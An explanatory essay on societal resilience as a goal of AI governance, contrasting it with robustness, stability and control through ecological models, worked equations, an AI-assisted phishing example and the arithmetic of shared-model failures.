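# Resilience as a Goal of AI Governance: What It Means and How It Differs from Robustness and Control

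## What AI policy means by societal resilience

Societal resilience is the capacity of a society's systems to keep their essential functions going through a shock, recover from it, and adapt afterwards. These systems include hospitals, power grids, banks, newspapers and elections. A shock is a disturbance to a system's normal operation, such as a flood or a computer virus at a hospital. Researchers on disasters, climate and public health used the idea before writers on artificial intelligence took it up. In AI policy, focusing on resilience means paying less attention to AI models and more to the world that has to live with them. People disagree about how much weight resilience should carry in AI governance, partly because they mean different things by the word.

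### One attack, step by step

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the differences with a case of spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages written to fool one particular person or firm. In the step the paper calls development, a company trains a general-purpose AI model that can write convincing personal messages. The model then becomes available to various users (diffusion), and a cybercriminal has it write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). An employee falls for one of them, and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files (initial harm). Finally, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

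Analysts have some choice about where one step ends and the next begins. Someone worried about break-ins to sensitive computers could treat the break-in as the initial harm, then look backwards for the uses of AI that might lead to it and forwards to the damage that might follow. The chain also covers accidents and some cases where an AI system acts without a user. An initial harm doesn't have to end badly. Bernardi and colleagues mention workers who lose their jobs to AI but end up better off, at least financially, because their compensation is worth more than their old wages.

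A policymaker can step in just before any of the five steps:

| Step to prevent or soften | Kind of measure | Examples against phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Development measure | Train the model to refuse harmful requests; make its output recognisable as AI-generated |
| Diffusion | Diffusion measure | Release the model in stages; offer it only through a service the developer can monitor; cut off customers who break the rules |
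| Use | Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; threaten credible punishment |
| Initial harm | Defence | Filter mail; train staff; let very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones; give staff who know the technology less reason to work for the foreign state |

Development and diffusion measures are capability-modifying, meaning they change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. Avoidance, defence and remedy are forms of adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread.

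A prison sentence counts as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters criminals beforehand. Planting false documents counts as remedy rather than defence, because it doesn't stop a break-in but makes what the thief steals less useful.

The line between changing the model and changing the world is also less clear than it appears in the table. Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a different danger, that institutions will hand high-stakes decisions to AI systems nobody can properly oversee. One defence they list is a considerable investment in making AI systems act as people wish. That is work on the model, and in the scheme's terms it looks more like a development measure. A budget for "adaptation" could therefore include a fair amount of what others would call AI safety research.

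They want both kinds of measure, and they give several reasons for not relying on measures aimed at the model alone. Training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would have to supervise a growing number of developers. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail. Users get around them with prompts or remove them from models they have downloaded, and thieves may take a model that its developer meant to keep private. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model with no information about virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists.

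The scheme also applies to harms other than theft. For fake videos of election candidates, avoidance might mean that social media companies ask for proof that a human is behind each account. Defence might mean records that let viewers check where a video came from. In an extreme case, the remedy is to hold the vote again, and Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to come up with possible measures, and make no claims about the merits of these particular ones.

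### Adaptation, and the capacity for it

The paper explicitly borrows this distinction from climate policy. Climate mitigation cuts net carbon dioxide emissions, the source of the problem, while climate adaptation deals with the change that happens anyway. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives flood defences and a different choice of crops as examples of adaptation. Neither approach replaces the other. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation accounts for 27% of all climate finance.

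The comparison with climate change is limited because scientists understand fairly well how carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas AI's part in a given harm is often indirect and hard to trace, as Bernardi and colleagues concede. The word "mitigation" can also cause confusion. In climate policy it means action at the source, but people in AI policy tend to use it for anything that reduces a risk, including a spam filter.

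Cars are the other precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes this to seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, and to speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving. This is a mixed example of societal resilience, because a seatbelt is a change to the car, and its nearest equivalent in AI may well be a safeguard inside the model.

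Adaptation in any of these fields takes more than one round. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps. Society identifies, forecasts and assesses the risks that AI brings, then finds and compares possible responses, then puts the better ones in place and measures whether they work. The cycle then starts again. With phishing, the first step could start before a model is released, if the developer tests how well it writes deceptive messages and shares the result. It would continue after release with reports of real attacks. The second step means weighing, say, the benefits of a stricter mail filter against the legitimate mail it would block. The third means getting many firms to install the filter and then checking whether fewer employees are fooled.

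Any of this can stall. Society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was common knowledge. Institutions may lack the money or skill to act, and governments may fail to coordinate. Delay is worst where the damage is hard to undo. Bernardi and colleagues worry that a major disruption of the labour market could cause instability that is harder to manage than the early stages of automation would have been. But some institutions have acted early. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

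Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient to advanced AI if it has a strong capacity to run this cycle. Resilience is therefore the ability to adapt, which is different from having already adapted to a particular threat. A firm with an excellent spam filter has adapted to phishing by email, but it is not resilient in this sense if it has no way of noticing that the criminals have moved to the telephone. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "capacity to adapt" is one standard meaning of resilience and that there are others.

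### Four functions, and a disagreement about shocks

Another definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for policymakers. Over 30 countries and international organisations helped to nominate its advisory panel. The report defines a resilient society as one that can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms, and it sorts measures by these four functions.

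Their examples for AI-assisted cyberattacks apply well to the arms manufacturer. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, helps the firm resist, since a stolen password alone no longer opens the files. If the attacker gets in anyway and starts to damage the network, the firm absorbs the attack by isolating the infected machines while backup systems carry on the critical work. It recovers by rebuilding from copies kept offline, without paying a ransom. It adapts by reporting the incident to a qualified body so that others can learn from it. Bengio and colleagues point out that one measure may serve several of these functions. They also find little concrete evidence so far on how well such measures work against AI.

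Researchers now use "adaptation" to mean different things. Bernardi and colleagues count multi-factor authentication as adaptation because it makes a break-in less likely without changing the AI model. Bengio and colleagues classify it as resistance and reserve "adaptation" for changes that make society less vulnerable to the next shock.

The larger difference is in how they define resilience. Bengio and colleagues count resistance as part of it, including measures that make a shock less likely to happen, such as third-party audits before a company deploys a model. Bernardi and colleagues use the word only for the capacity to spot threats and respond to them. An audit can supply information that this capacity needs, and a mail filter can be one of its products, but neither is resilience in their sense. A health ministry that bought authentication software for every hospital could report a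 gain in resilience under the broad definition, but under the narrow one it would have to show that it could spot the next threat and respond to it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who want resilience at the centre of AI policy, use a shorter definition. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines resilience as the capacity of a system "to withstand and adapt to harm". Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the institute published a year earlier, quotes a longer definition from Marchant and Stevens, who write on the governance of emerging technologies. Under that definition, a resilient system may change a good deal as long as it protects its core values and functions.

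Narayanan and Kapoor use "shock" in a more unusual sense, because a shock need not have hurt anyone yet. A sudden jump in what attackers can do is a shock, and so is the public release or theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). Resilience then means making harm less likely after the shock, and less severe if it happens anyway.

In the phishing case, this means the shock is the model's diffusion, and everything the arms manufacturer does to protect itself takes effect after the shock. Bengio and colleagues describe resistance as reducing the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs, and their cyberattack examples make most sense if the shock is the attack itself. So the two groups could agree on all the software the firm should buy and still disagree on whether preventing shocks is part of resilience. For Narayanan and Kapoor, preventing this shock would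 mean keeping the model out of circulation. That is nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands, which they present as the opposite of a resilience strategy.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) helps clarify some of this by dividing resilience into capacities. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond to a disruption, absorb it and recover. Adaptive capacity, which is close to what Bernardi and colleagues call resilience, is the longer-term ability to plan for future challenges and adjust to them. Transformative capacity is the ability to put the whole system on a new path, which can involve fundamental change in its institutions. Counting this as resilience conflicts with the definition from Marchant and Stevens, on which a system that gets through a shock keeps "essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore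 identity". Suppose the arms manufacturer gives up email for confidential work and reorganises around something else. Whether its old system was resilient or came to an end depends on which definition one uses.

Another use of the word concerns power more than damage. *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defines strategic resilience as a human society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. The worry is that people lose proficiency in tasks they delegate to AI while AI develops abilities beyond human expertise. A firm whose security staff could no longer judge a suspicious email without an AI filter would be weak in this sense, even if the filter never missed a malicious email.

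### From a branch of control to a fourth pillar

Researchers have also changed their minds about where resilience belongs. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sorted these priorities into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control. It covered research on societal resilience in a single paragraph at the very end of the control chapter.

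The placement makes sense given what they meant by control. In engineering, controlling a system means steering it to a chosen state by measuring and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Tegmark and colleagues started with monitoring and correcting a deployed AI system, extended the monitoring to the wider ecosystem of models, users and hardware, and then included society's economic and security infrastructure, which would have to adjust to what AI did. In this view, a bank tightening its checks after a wave of fraud is another feedback loop.

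The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, dropped this arrangement and gave societal resilience its own section as a fourth pillar. Casper and Mindermann made the change because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown over the intervening year, and they concluded that efforts to prevent harm were insufficient alone. They place all four pillars within a model of defence in depth, which uses several protective layers so that no single failure is decisive. Their account of resilience also adds "identify" before the four verbs that Bengio and colleagues use, and so includes something like the first step of the adaptation cycle.

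The pillar is much larger than the old paragraph, partly because other material moved into it. Monitoring of the AI ecosystem was classed as control in 2025 and is now classed as resilience, where it includes tracking who uses large amounts of computing power and which customers of an AI service look malicious. The pillar also covers identity systems and institutions for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little or no human oversight.

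Some of this fits poorly with the rest. A provider that finds a phishing gang among its customers and closes their account has changed who can use the model, which Bernardi and colleagues would call a diffusion measure. Still, the reclassification shows that a large group of specialists from 13 countries now expects prevention to fail some of the time, though not how well the new pillar would work when it does.

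### Neighbouring words and open questions

Resilience is easily confused with robustness, stability and control. A resilient system may need some of each, but none of them amounts to resilience. A firm's mail system is robust if it keeps performing acceptably across a stated range of attacks without having to change. It is stable if it tends to stay in, or return to, a particular state after a small disturbance, like a server that restarts itself after a crash. Control has both an engineering and a political sense, and in AI governance it usually means deciding what AI companies may build, who may have it and what it may do.

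A problem is systemic when it belongs to a whole network of connected systems rather than to any one part. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Thousands of firms that relied on one AI mail filter could face a similar problem if the filter failed everywhere at once.

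People who accept most of this vocabulary still disagree about the role resilience should play in AI governance. Kapoor and Narayanan would make it the main aim. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one layer that complements technical safeguards and companies' risk management. Others hold that prevention and control have to come first, because there may be harms no society can recover from. Some object to the goal itself, arguing that the social order that survives a shock may be unjust and deserve to end.

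Much of this disagreement depends on questions that people could answer or at least argue about more precisely, so better definitions will not settle it. One question is whether a government can aim at resilience at all, or whether people only apply the word afterwards to whatever survived. Another is whether defences can be ready before a new capability spreads from its first developer to everyone else. A third is how anyone could tell, before a shock comes, whether a country's heavy spending on resilience had worked.

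## How resilience differs from robustness, stability and control

Ecologists and engineers defined resilience, robustness, stability and control decades before AI policy borrowed the terms. They used resilience to mean either how fast a system returns to normal or how large a shock it can take before it stops returning. One system can recover faster than another but withstand only smaller shocks. A ministry that funds "resilience" without specifying which meaning it intends may pay for quick repairs to a service that is close to collapse.

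### Speed of return and size of shock

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two properties that other ecologists had both called stability. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. An equilibrium is a state in which the forces on a system balance, so it stays there. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Holling defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the system's parts.

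Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was extremely rare in between. An outbreak kills most of the mature balsam fir and leaves spruce, birch and young fir to grow up together. Fir then slowly crowds out the other trees until the next outbreak. Populations swing so widely that the forest is very unstable by his definition. But all the species have persisted for centuries, and he argued that they did so because of the swings, without which the fir would have excluded its competitors.

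The lake trout population of Lake Michigan appears to have been stable but not resilient. From 1898 to 1940 the catch stayed around six million pounds a year. It rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, an invading predator that was still scarce at the time. Holling thought the underlying cause was fishing, which had reduced the population's ability to absorb a surprise during decades when nothing looked wrong. He inferred this from similar collapses in several lakes, since nobody had measured the trout's resilience beforehand, and he admitted that his sample of cases was biased.

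Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, used "resilience" for two different properties. Engineering resilience is a system's resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed with which it returns there. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it changes regime, meaning that different variables and processes start to control its behaviour.

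Other ecologists kept the word for speed alone. Stuart Pimm, in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems* (1984), reviewed five components of stability, which Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues (2016), in *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability*, restate with Pimm as a co-author:

- Asymptotic stability is whether a system returns to equilibrium at all after a small disturbance.
- Variability is how much it fluctuates over time or across space.
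- Persistence is how long it stays in the same state.
- Resistance compares some variable, such as the number of fish, before and after a disturbance.
- Resilience is the rate of return, which ecologists often express as the time a displacement takes to shrink to a set fraction of its original size.

Holling's 1973 definition of stability is close to Pimm's 1984 definition of resilience. Donohue and colleagues object that Holling's concept of resilience combines several components, and that reducing them to one number can hide much of the damage a disturbance does.

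### A model with a threshold

*Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) illustrates the difference with people moving about on a raft that has a heavy weight fixed on top. The raft tilts and settles again after small movements, but it flips if everyone rushes to one side. The heavier the weight, the less movement it takes to flip the raft, and with enough weight it flips whatever the passengers do. The movements represent shocks, and the weight represents a slow pressure that determines how large a shock the raft can take.

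The same behaviour appears in a one-line equation:

dx/dt = x − x³ − h

Suppose x measures how well a country's electronic payment system works. Near x = 1, payments go through and people trust them. Near x = −1, people have given up on the system and use cash. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. The pressure h might be a steady flow of AI-assisted fraud, and a shock is a sudden change in x itself, such as one caused by a week-long outage. The numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has fitted this equation to a real payment system. The equation is useful because it is about the simplest one with two lasting states and a pressure that can remove one of them.

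With no pressure (h = 0), the right-hand side is zero at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1, so these are the equilibria. At x = 0.5 it equals 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the service improves towards 1. At x = −0.5 it is negative, so the service declines towards −1. The threshold therefore lies at 0. All states above it form the good state's basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system returns to the same long-run condition. From x = 1, a shock that lowers x by 0.9 does no lasting damage, but one that lowers it by 1.1 does permanent damage unless someone intervenes.

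The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², determines the speed of return. At x = 1 the slope is −2, so a small displacement shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2, and about 37% of it is left after half a unit of time.

Now raise the pressure and solve the equation again:

| Pressure h | Good state | Distance to threshold | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
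| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| above 0.385 | none | none | none |

At h = 0.3 the service has lost about a fifth of its quality, but its room to absorb shocks has shrunk by more than half. Someone who looked only at quality would underestimate the danger.

The good state disappears at about 0.385 because that is the largest value x − x³ can take when x is between 0 and 1. No working state can balance a greater pressure, so above that level the payment system slides to the bad state without any shock. Cutting the fraud back to zero doesn't bring it back, because the bad state is still an equilibrium at h = 0 and the system is already in it. In this model h would have to go below −0.385, which means active support on a large scale. Mathematicians call this dependence on the route taken hysteresis. Holling saw something like it in the Great Lakes, where lake herring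 and whitefish didn't recover after people fished them less.

### Reading the terms off the model

The return rate measures stability, in the sense of returning after a small disturbance, regardless of whether the state is good. At h = 0.3 the bad state has a return rate of 2.8, more than three times that of the good state. It is also more resilient, since it lies 1.46 from the threshold. As a real example, Linkov, Trump and Hynes (2019), in *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*, a paper for the OECD, describe the Pacific's "dead zones", which have too little oxygen for almost any marine life, as fundamentally resilient systems.

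Robustness requires a standard and a stated range of conditions. Suppose the regulator requires x to stay at 0.7 or higher for every steady pressure h between 0 and 0.35. The payment system passes, since its good state at h = 0.35 is about 0.71. But at that pressure the threshold is only 0.29 away from the good state, so a shock of 0.3 would tip the system into the bad state. The regulator's standard doesn't cover such sudden shocks.

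Ecological resilience is the distance to the threshold, but Holling also proposed another measure. He pictured the system moving across a landscape, with the equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, and measured the height of the lowest point on the rim. For this model, the height of the landscape at x is x⁴/4 − x²/2 + hx. As h rises from 0 to 0.3, the rim's height above the good state falls from 0.25 to about 0.025. The system loses 90% of its resilience by this measure and 55% by distance, so even within Holling's meaning of resilience, the figure depends on the measure used.

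The return rate and the distance to the threshold fall together in the table, but one can be high while the other is low. Multiplying the whole right-hand side by 10 makes everything happen ten times faster. At h = 0.3 the return rate is then 8.6, while the threshold is still 0.45 away. The original system at h = 0 has a return rate of 2 and a threshold 1.0 away, so the faster system has more engineering resilience but less ecological resilience. A bank that restores its servers within minutes could be in this position if its customers are nearly ready to leave.

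Tests with small shocks may also be a poor guide to how a system recovers from a large one. With h = 0 and the original speed, x takes about 1.3 units of time to recover to 0.9 after a shock moves it from 1 to 0.5. If the shock moves x to 0.01, just above the threshold, recovery takes about 5.3 units, and if it moves x to −0.01, x never recovers. *Return times and resilience*, an appendix to the raft paper, states more generally that a system can return very fast near its equilibrium and very slowly near its threshold. It warns that people who take stability against small shocks as proof of stability against large ones will see no need for precautions.

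All of this assumes a threshold. In the simpler equation dx/dt = 1 − x − h, there is one equilibrium and the system returns to it from anywhere, so the speed of return is the only kind of resilience to measure. Holling recognised in 1996 that the choice between his two definitions depends on whether more than one stable state exists. Donohue and colleagues accept that some ecosystems have tipping points but see no reason to think that all of them do. The same caution applies to AI. A bank run plausibly has a threshold, because each customer who leaves gives others a reason to follow, so ecological resilience is the better measure there. The slow loss of writing skills among office workers may not have a threshold, in which case ecological resilience would not apply.

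### What a controller hides

Suppose the banks add control in the engineering sense: an anti-fraud team that cancels the pressure, but only up to 0.2. The equation becomes

dx/dt = x − x³ − h + u

where u is the team's effort. It equals h until h reaches 0.2 and stays at 0.2 after that.

As fraud rises from 0 to 0.2, the service does not visibly change. The good state stays at exactly 1, small disturbances still fade at a rate of 2, and the threshold is still 1.0 away. Above 0.2, only the remaining pressure, h − 0.2, affects the system. At h = 0.5, it therefore behaves like the uncontrolled system at 0.3, with x at 0.79. The good state disappears when the remaining pressure passes 0.385, at an h of about 0.585.

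With the team in place, the payment system survives pressures that would have destroyed it before. At a fraud level of h = 0.2 the service looks perfect, but the team has no spare capacity and about a third of the total margin of 0.585 is gone. Between 0.385 and 0.585 the good state exists only because the team keeps working. If an attack disables the team at h = 0.5, the payment system slides into the bad state, even though the same level of fraud had seemed manageable. A regulator who monitors only the quality of payments will miss the early warning, which appears in u, the amount of effort needed to keep the service normal.

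People may also respond to a period of stability by putting more pressure on the system. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada successfully sprayed insecticide against the budworm, and the pulp industry built more mills. According to Holling, the spraying left larger areas of moderately infested, increasingly uniform forest, which created a risk of worse outbreaks than any before. In the late 1970s, a forest inventory in New Brunswick found too little wood for the existing mills. Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America similarly made catches larger and more predictable, which attracted more fishing, and the fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks.

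Control can also change the underlying system, which the equation above leaves out. On the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds grazed heavily for short periods and then moved on. This kept a balance between productive grasses and deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers replaced these bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The land yielded more for a while, but the productive grasses crowded out the deep-rooted ones. Droughts that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the land to shrub.

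Successful control does not always end in collapse. Holling's counterexample was warm-blooded animals, which keep their body temperature within a narrow band, dangerously close to the lethal limit, and have done very well. In his comparison, the range of internal temperatures that animals survive was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals, whose surroundings vary less, and 20 for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that reducing variation inevitably reduces resilience in the part under control. The comparison is limited support for "inevitably", because the three groups differ in many other ways. Still, birds and mammals can use habitats that are closed to cold-blooded animals, so gains elsewhere can make up for the lost resilience. Holling also thought that the kind of control matters. Five overlapping mechanisms regulate body temperature,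 none of them especially efficient, whereas the foresters relied heavily on spraying.

Control in the AI governance sense can act earlier than the anti-fraud team. A law that keeps fraud-capable models away from criminals would keep h low in the first place, whereas the team offsets pressure already on the system. Either can keep payments running normally but leave people unsure how the system would cope without it. That is a reason to test how the system copes when a control fails, but not a reason to go without the control, since at h = 0.5 the payment system would be worse off without one.

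### Adapting and transforming

The equation does not include learning, such as the banks noticing that their team is at its limit and deciding to hire more people. Hiring might raise the most the team can offset from 0.2 to 0.3, which would move the collapse point from 0.585 to 0.685. A society that is good at making such decisions in time has adaptive capacity.

In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) define resilience in much the same words as Marchant and Stevens, as a capacity to reorganise under disturbance while remaining essentially the same system. They define adaptability as "the capacity of actors in a system to influence resilience", and transformability as the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when existing conditions make the old one untenable.

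Walker and colleagues also divide resilience into four components, three of which correspond roughly to features of the model. Latitude, the width of the basin, is how far a system can change before it loses the ability to recover. Resistance is how hard it is to change the system, which depends on how steep and deep the basin is. Precariousness is how close the system currently is to a threshold. The fourth, panarchy, is the influence of systems at larger and smaller scales, which a one-line equation cannot represent.

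The payment system shows how adaptability and transformability differ. Hiring more investigators or reducing fraud moves the system away from the threshold and keeps it recognisably the same. If the country replaces card payments with a different network under different rules, it has transformed the system, and it no longer makes sense to ask how far the old one was from its threshold. Folke and colleagues argue, in an article in the anthology *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, that transformation at a small scale can support resilience at a larger one. For example, a bank might help save the payment system as a whole by closing its online service for good. The bank's own service would not survive, so anyone who measures resilience has to specify which system they are measuring.

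### The price of preparing for the expected

Engineers who design for robustness usually start from a list of disturbances. Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, a paper on wireless networks, describes robustness as maintaining performance over a limited and known range of stressors, often by optimising for the worst case within that range. Reliability measures how often failures occur. A wireless link with 99% reliability loses at most one data packet in a hundred within a set period, which gives little assurance that it won't lose many in a row. Engineers who design for resilience expect something unforeseen to happen, so they rely on the system's ability to reorganise during a disruption and recover from it. Bennis calls robust control inherently fragile because it handles only the uncertainties its designers knew about.

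Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle studied the trade-off between withstanding expected disturbances and being vulnerable to unexpected ones, under the name "highly optimised tolerance". In one of their models, a designer plants trees on a grid and leaves gaps as firebreaks. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A designer who knows where sparks usually fall can put most of the firebreaks there and save a great deal of timber. The forest then copes very well with the usual pattern of sparks, but it can suffer huge fires if the pattern changes or a firebreak has a flaw.

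A smaller version with invented numbers shows why. A forest has 100 trees in the west and 100 in the east, and the owner can divide it into at most eight blocks. Each spark burns the whole block it lands in, and nine sparks in ten fall in the west. The best plan is six blocks in the west, with about 17 trees each, and two in the east, with 50 each. The average fire then burns 20 trees, compared with 25 if the owner makes four equal blocks on each side. Suppose the climate shifts and nine sparks in ten fall in the east. The average fire then burns about 47 trees in the forest with six western blocks, but still 25 in the evenly divided one.

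The owner made no mistake, given what anyone knew at the time. The fragility comes from dividing a fixed budget according to a forecast, and a larger budget would reduce losses under both patterns. So robustness against known threats doesn't necessarily make a system worse at handling unknown ones, but it does when it uses up money, staff or attention that would otherwise have provided general protection.

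Linkov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for government: measures that make a system more resilient to some stresses can leave it more brittle under others later. They recommend a "threat agnostic" approach, which prepares for disruption without trying to identify each threat. Ludwig and colleagues, however, hold that nobody can decide whether a system is stable without specifying the disturbances and what counts as a loss of integrity. The two positions are compatible. Spare staff and offline backups help against many threats that nobody has named, but anyone who claims that one country is more resilient than another has to say which shocks the comparison covers.

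### Adding up an outage

Earthquake engineers needed a number they could calculate for a hospital or a water supply. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed one in 2003. Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of normal. The loss of resilience is

∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

taken from the moment of the shock to full recovery. On a graph, it is the area between the line of full service and the line of actual service, and its unit is the percent-day.

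Suppose a cyberattack cuts a hospital's service to 40% of normal, and service recovers in a straight line over five days. On a graph of service over time, the loss is the area of a triangle 60 points high and five days long, which is 60 × 5 ÷ 2 = 150 percent-days. If a different attack cuts service only to 80%, but recovery takes 30 days, the loss is 20 × 30 ÷ 2 = 300 percent-days. The second attack looks milder on the first day but does twice as much damage by this measure, because the length of the recovery counts as much as the depth of the fall.

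This is useful for planning, since a hospital can compare how many percent-days a given sum would save if spent on stronger defences or on faster repairs. Bruneau and Reinhorn treat robustness and rapidity as ends, and redundancy and resourcefulness as means of achieving them. Robustness here means how much service remains after the shock, which is narrower than keeping performance acceptable across a range of disturbances. Their definition of resilience also includes reducing the chance of a shock, as does the broad definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

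The measure weights every percent-day equally, although percent-days often differ in importance. If the hospital needs at least 50% of its capacity to run its emergency department, the first attack closes the department for about 20 hours and the second never closes it, yet the second has the worse score. A complete shutdown for a day and a half comes to 150 percent-days, the same as the first attack. For essential functions, a planner would need to set a minimum level of service as well as add up the area.

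The measure also suits only outages that end. If service never returns to normal, the loss keeps growing, so the total depends on when counting stops. Two hospitals might each lose 150 percent-days, even though one was a single resignation away from closing permanently. The area reflects how far a system fell and how fast it recovered, but not how close it came to a threshold, which is again the difference between Holling's two kinds of resilience. It also doesn't directly count learning, which shows up only if the next outage is smaller.

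### The terms applied to AI

In 2015, the safety engineer David Woods distinguished four senses of "resilience". The first is rebound, or getting back to normal after a shock. The second is robustness. The third, graceful extensibility, is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits, as a bank does when it enlarges an overwhelmed anti-fraud team. The fourth, sustained adaptability, is the ability to keep adapting over long periods as conditions change. Antifragility, the idea that some systems gain from shocks, goes further than any of these.

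*The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems* (Vert and Sharpanskykh, 2026) draws on 88 review papers and identifies 484 ways of conceptualising the resilience of systems that combine people and technology. Four elements kept recurring: something positive, a negative event, certain actions, and constraints on those actions. Vert and Sharpanskykh conclude that many of the competing views are complementary. That may be true of how people phrase their definitions, but the practical problem remains, because two people can agree on all four elements and still disagree about whether the fast system or the distant-threshold system is more resilient.

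Societal resilience to AI combines several of these senses. A society can have robust models, controlled models and stable institutions and still be exposed:

| Term | What it means | Example | How things can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robust model | Its performance stays acceptable across a stated range of conditions, without retraining | A fraud-detection model catches 95% of fraudulent payments in every category on a test list | Criminals invent a kind of fraud that isn't on the list |
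| A controlled model | Its operators measure and correct what it does, or a government decides who may have it and for what purposes | Only licensed banks may use a powerful model | A developer abroad releases an equally capable model to everyone |
| A stable institution | It returns to its usual state after a small disturbance | A court clears a backlog of AI-written claims within a week | Ten times as many claims arrive and hearings stop, or the usual state was already unfair |
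| A resilient society | Its essential functions continue through a shock, recover and adapt | An attack closes a large bank, people pay by other means, and regulators fix the weakness | The bank itself may never reopen, and a larger shock could still stop payments altogether |

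## How shared AI systems make failures spread

A hospital service can be unreliable even when each of its hospitals is reliable, because several may fail at once. Engineers usually test one part at a time, which doesn't show how often several parts will fail together. That depends on how the parts are connected, so the problem is systemic. AI adds several kinds of connection. Institutions buy the same models from the same suppliers, linked processes run too fast for anyone to intervene, AI agents copy one another, and staff lose the skills they would need if the system went down.

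### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose five hospitals each use a different AI tool to manage admissions, and a hospital has to close for the day if its tool fails. Each tool fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail on a given day is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, so this would happen about once in 27 million years. If the hospitals share one model that also fails on 1% of days, all five close on the same day three or four times a year.

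| Arrangement | Average closures per day | Days with any closure | Days with all five closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools, nothing shared | 0.05 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Separate tools, one failure in ten from a shared cause | 0.05 | 4.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared model | 0.05 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in every row, so an inspector who visits the hospitals one by one can't tell the arrangements apart. Sharing even reduces the number of days on which at least one hospital closes.

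In the middle row, the hospitals use tools from different companies, but the tools might all run in the same data centre. That small overlap makes a total closure ten million times as likely as if nothing were shared. A figure like 10⁻¹⁰ is therefore reliable only if the failures are independent, which is hard to establish for software.

Simultaneous closures do more damage because hospitals take in one another's patients. Suppose each hospital has 100 beds and 80 patients. If one closes, the other four have exactly 80 free beds between them, but if all five close, 400 patients have nowhere to go. Over a year, the shared model leaves 1,460 patients without a bed for a day, while the independent tools leave about 36, nearly all of them on days when two hospitals close at once.

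### Common suppliers

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a well-documented failure of shared software, though it did not involve an AI model. The cybersecurity company sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, and they crashed. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand because they couldn't install the fix over the internet.

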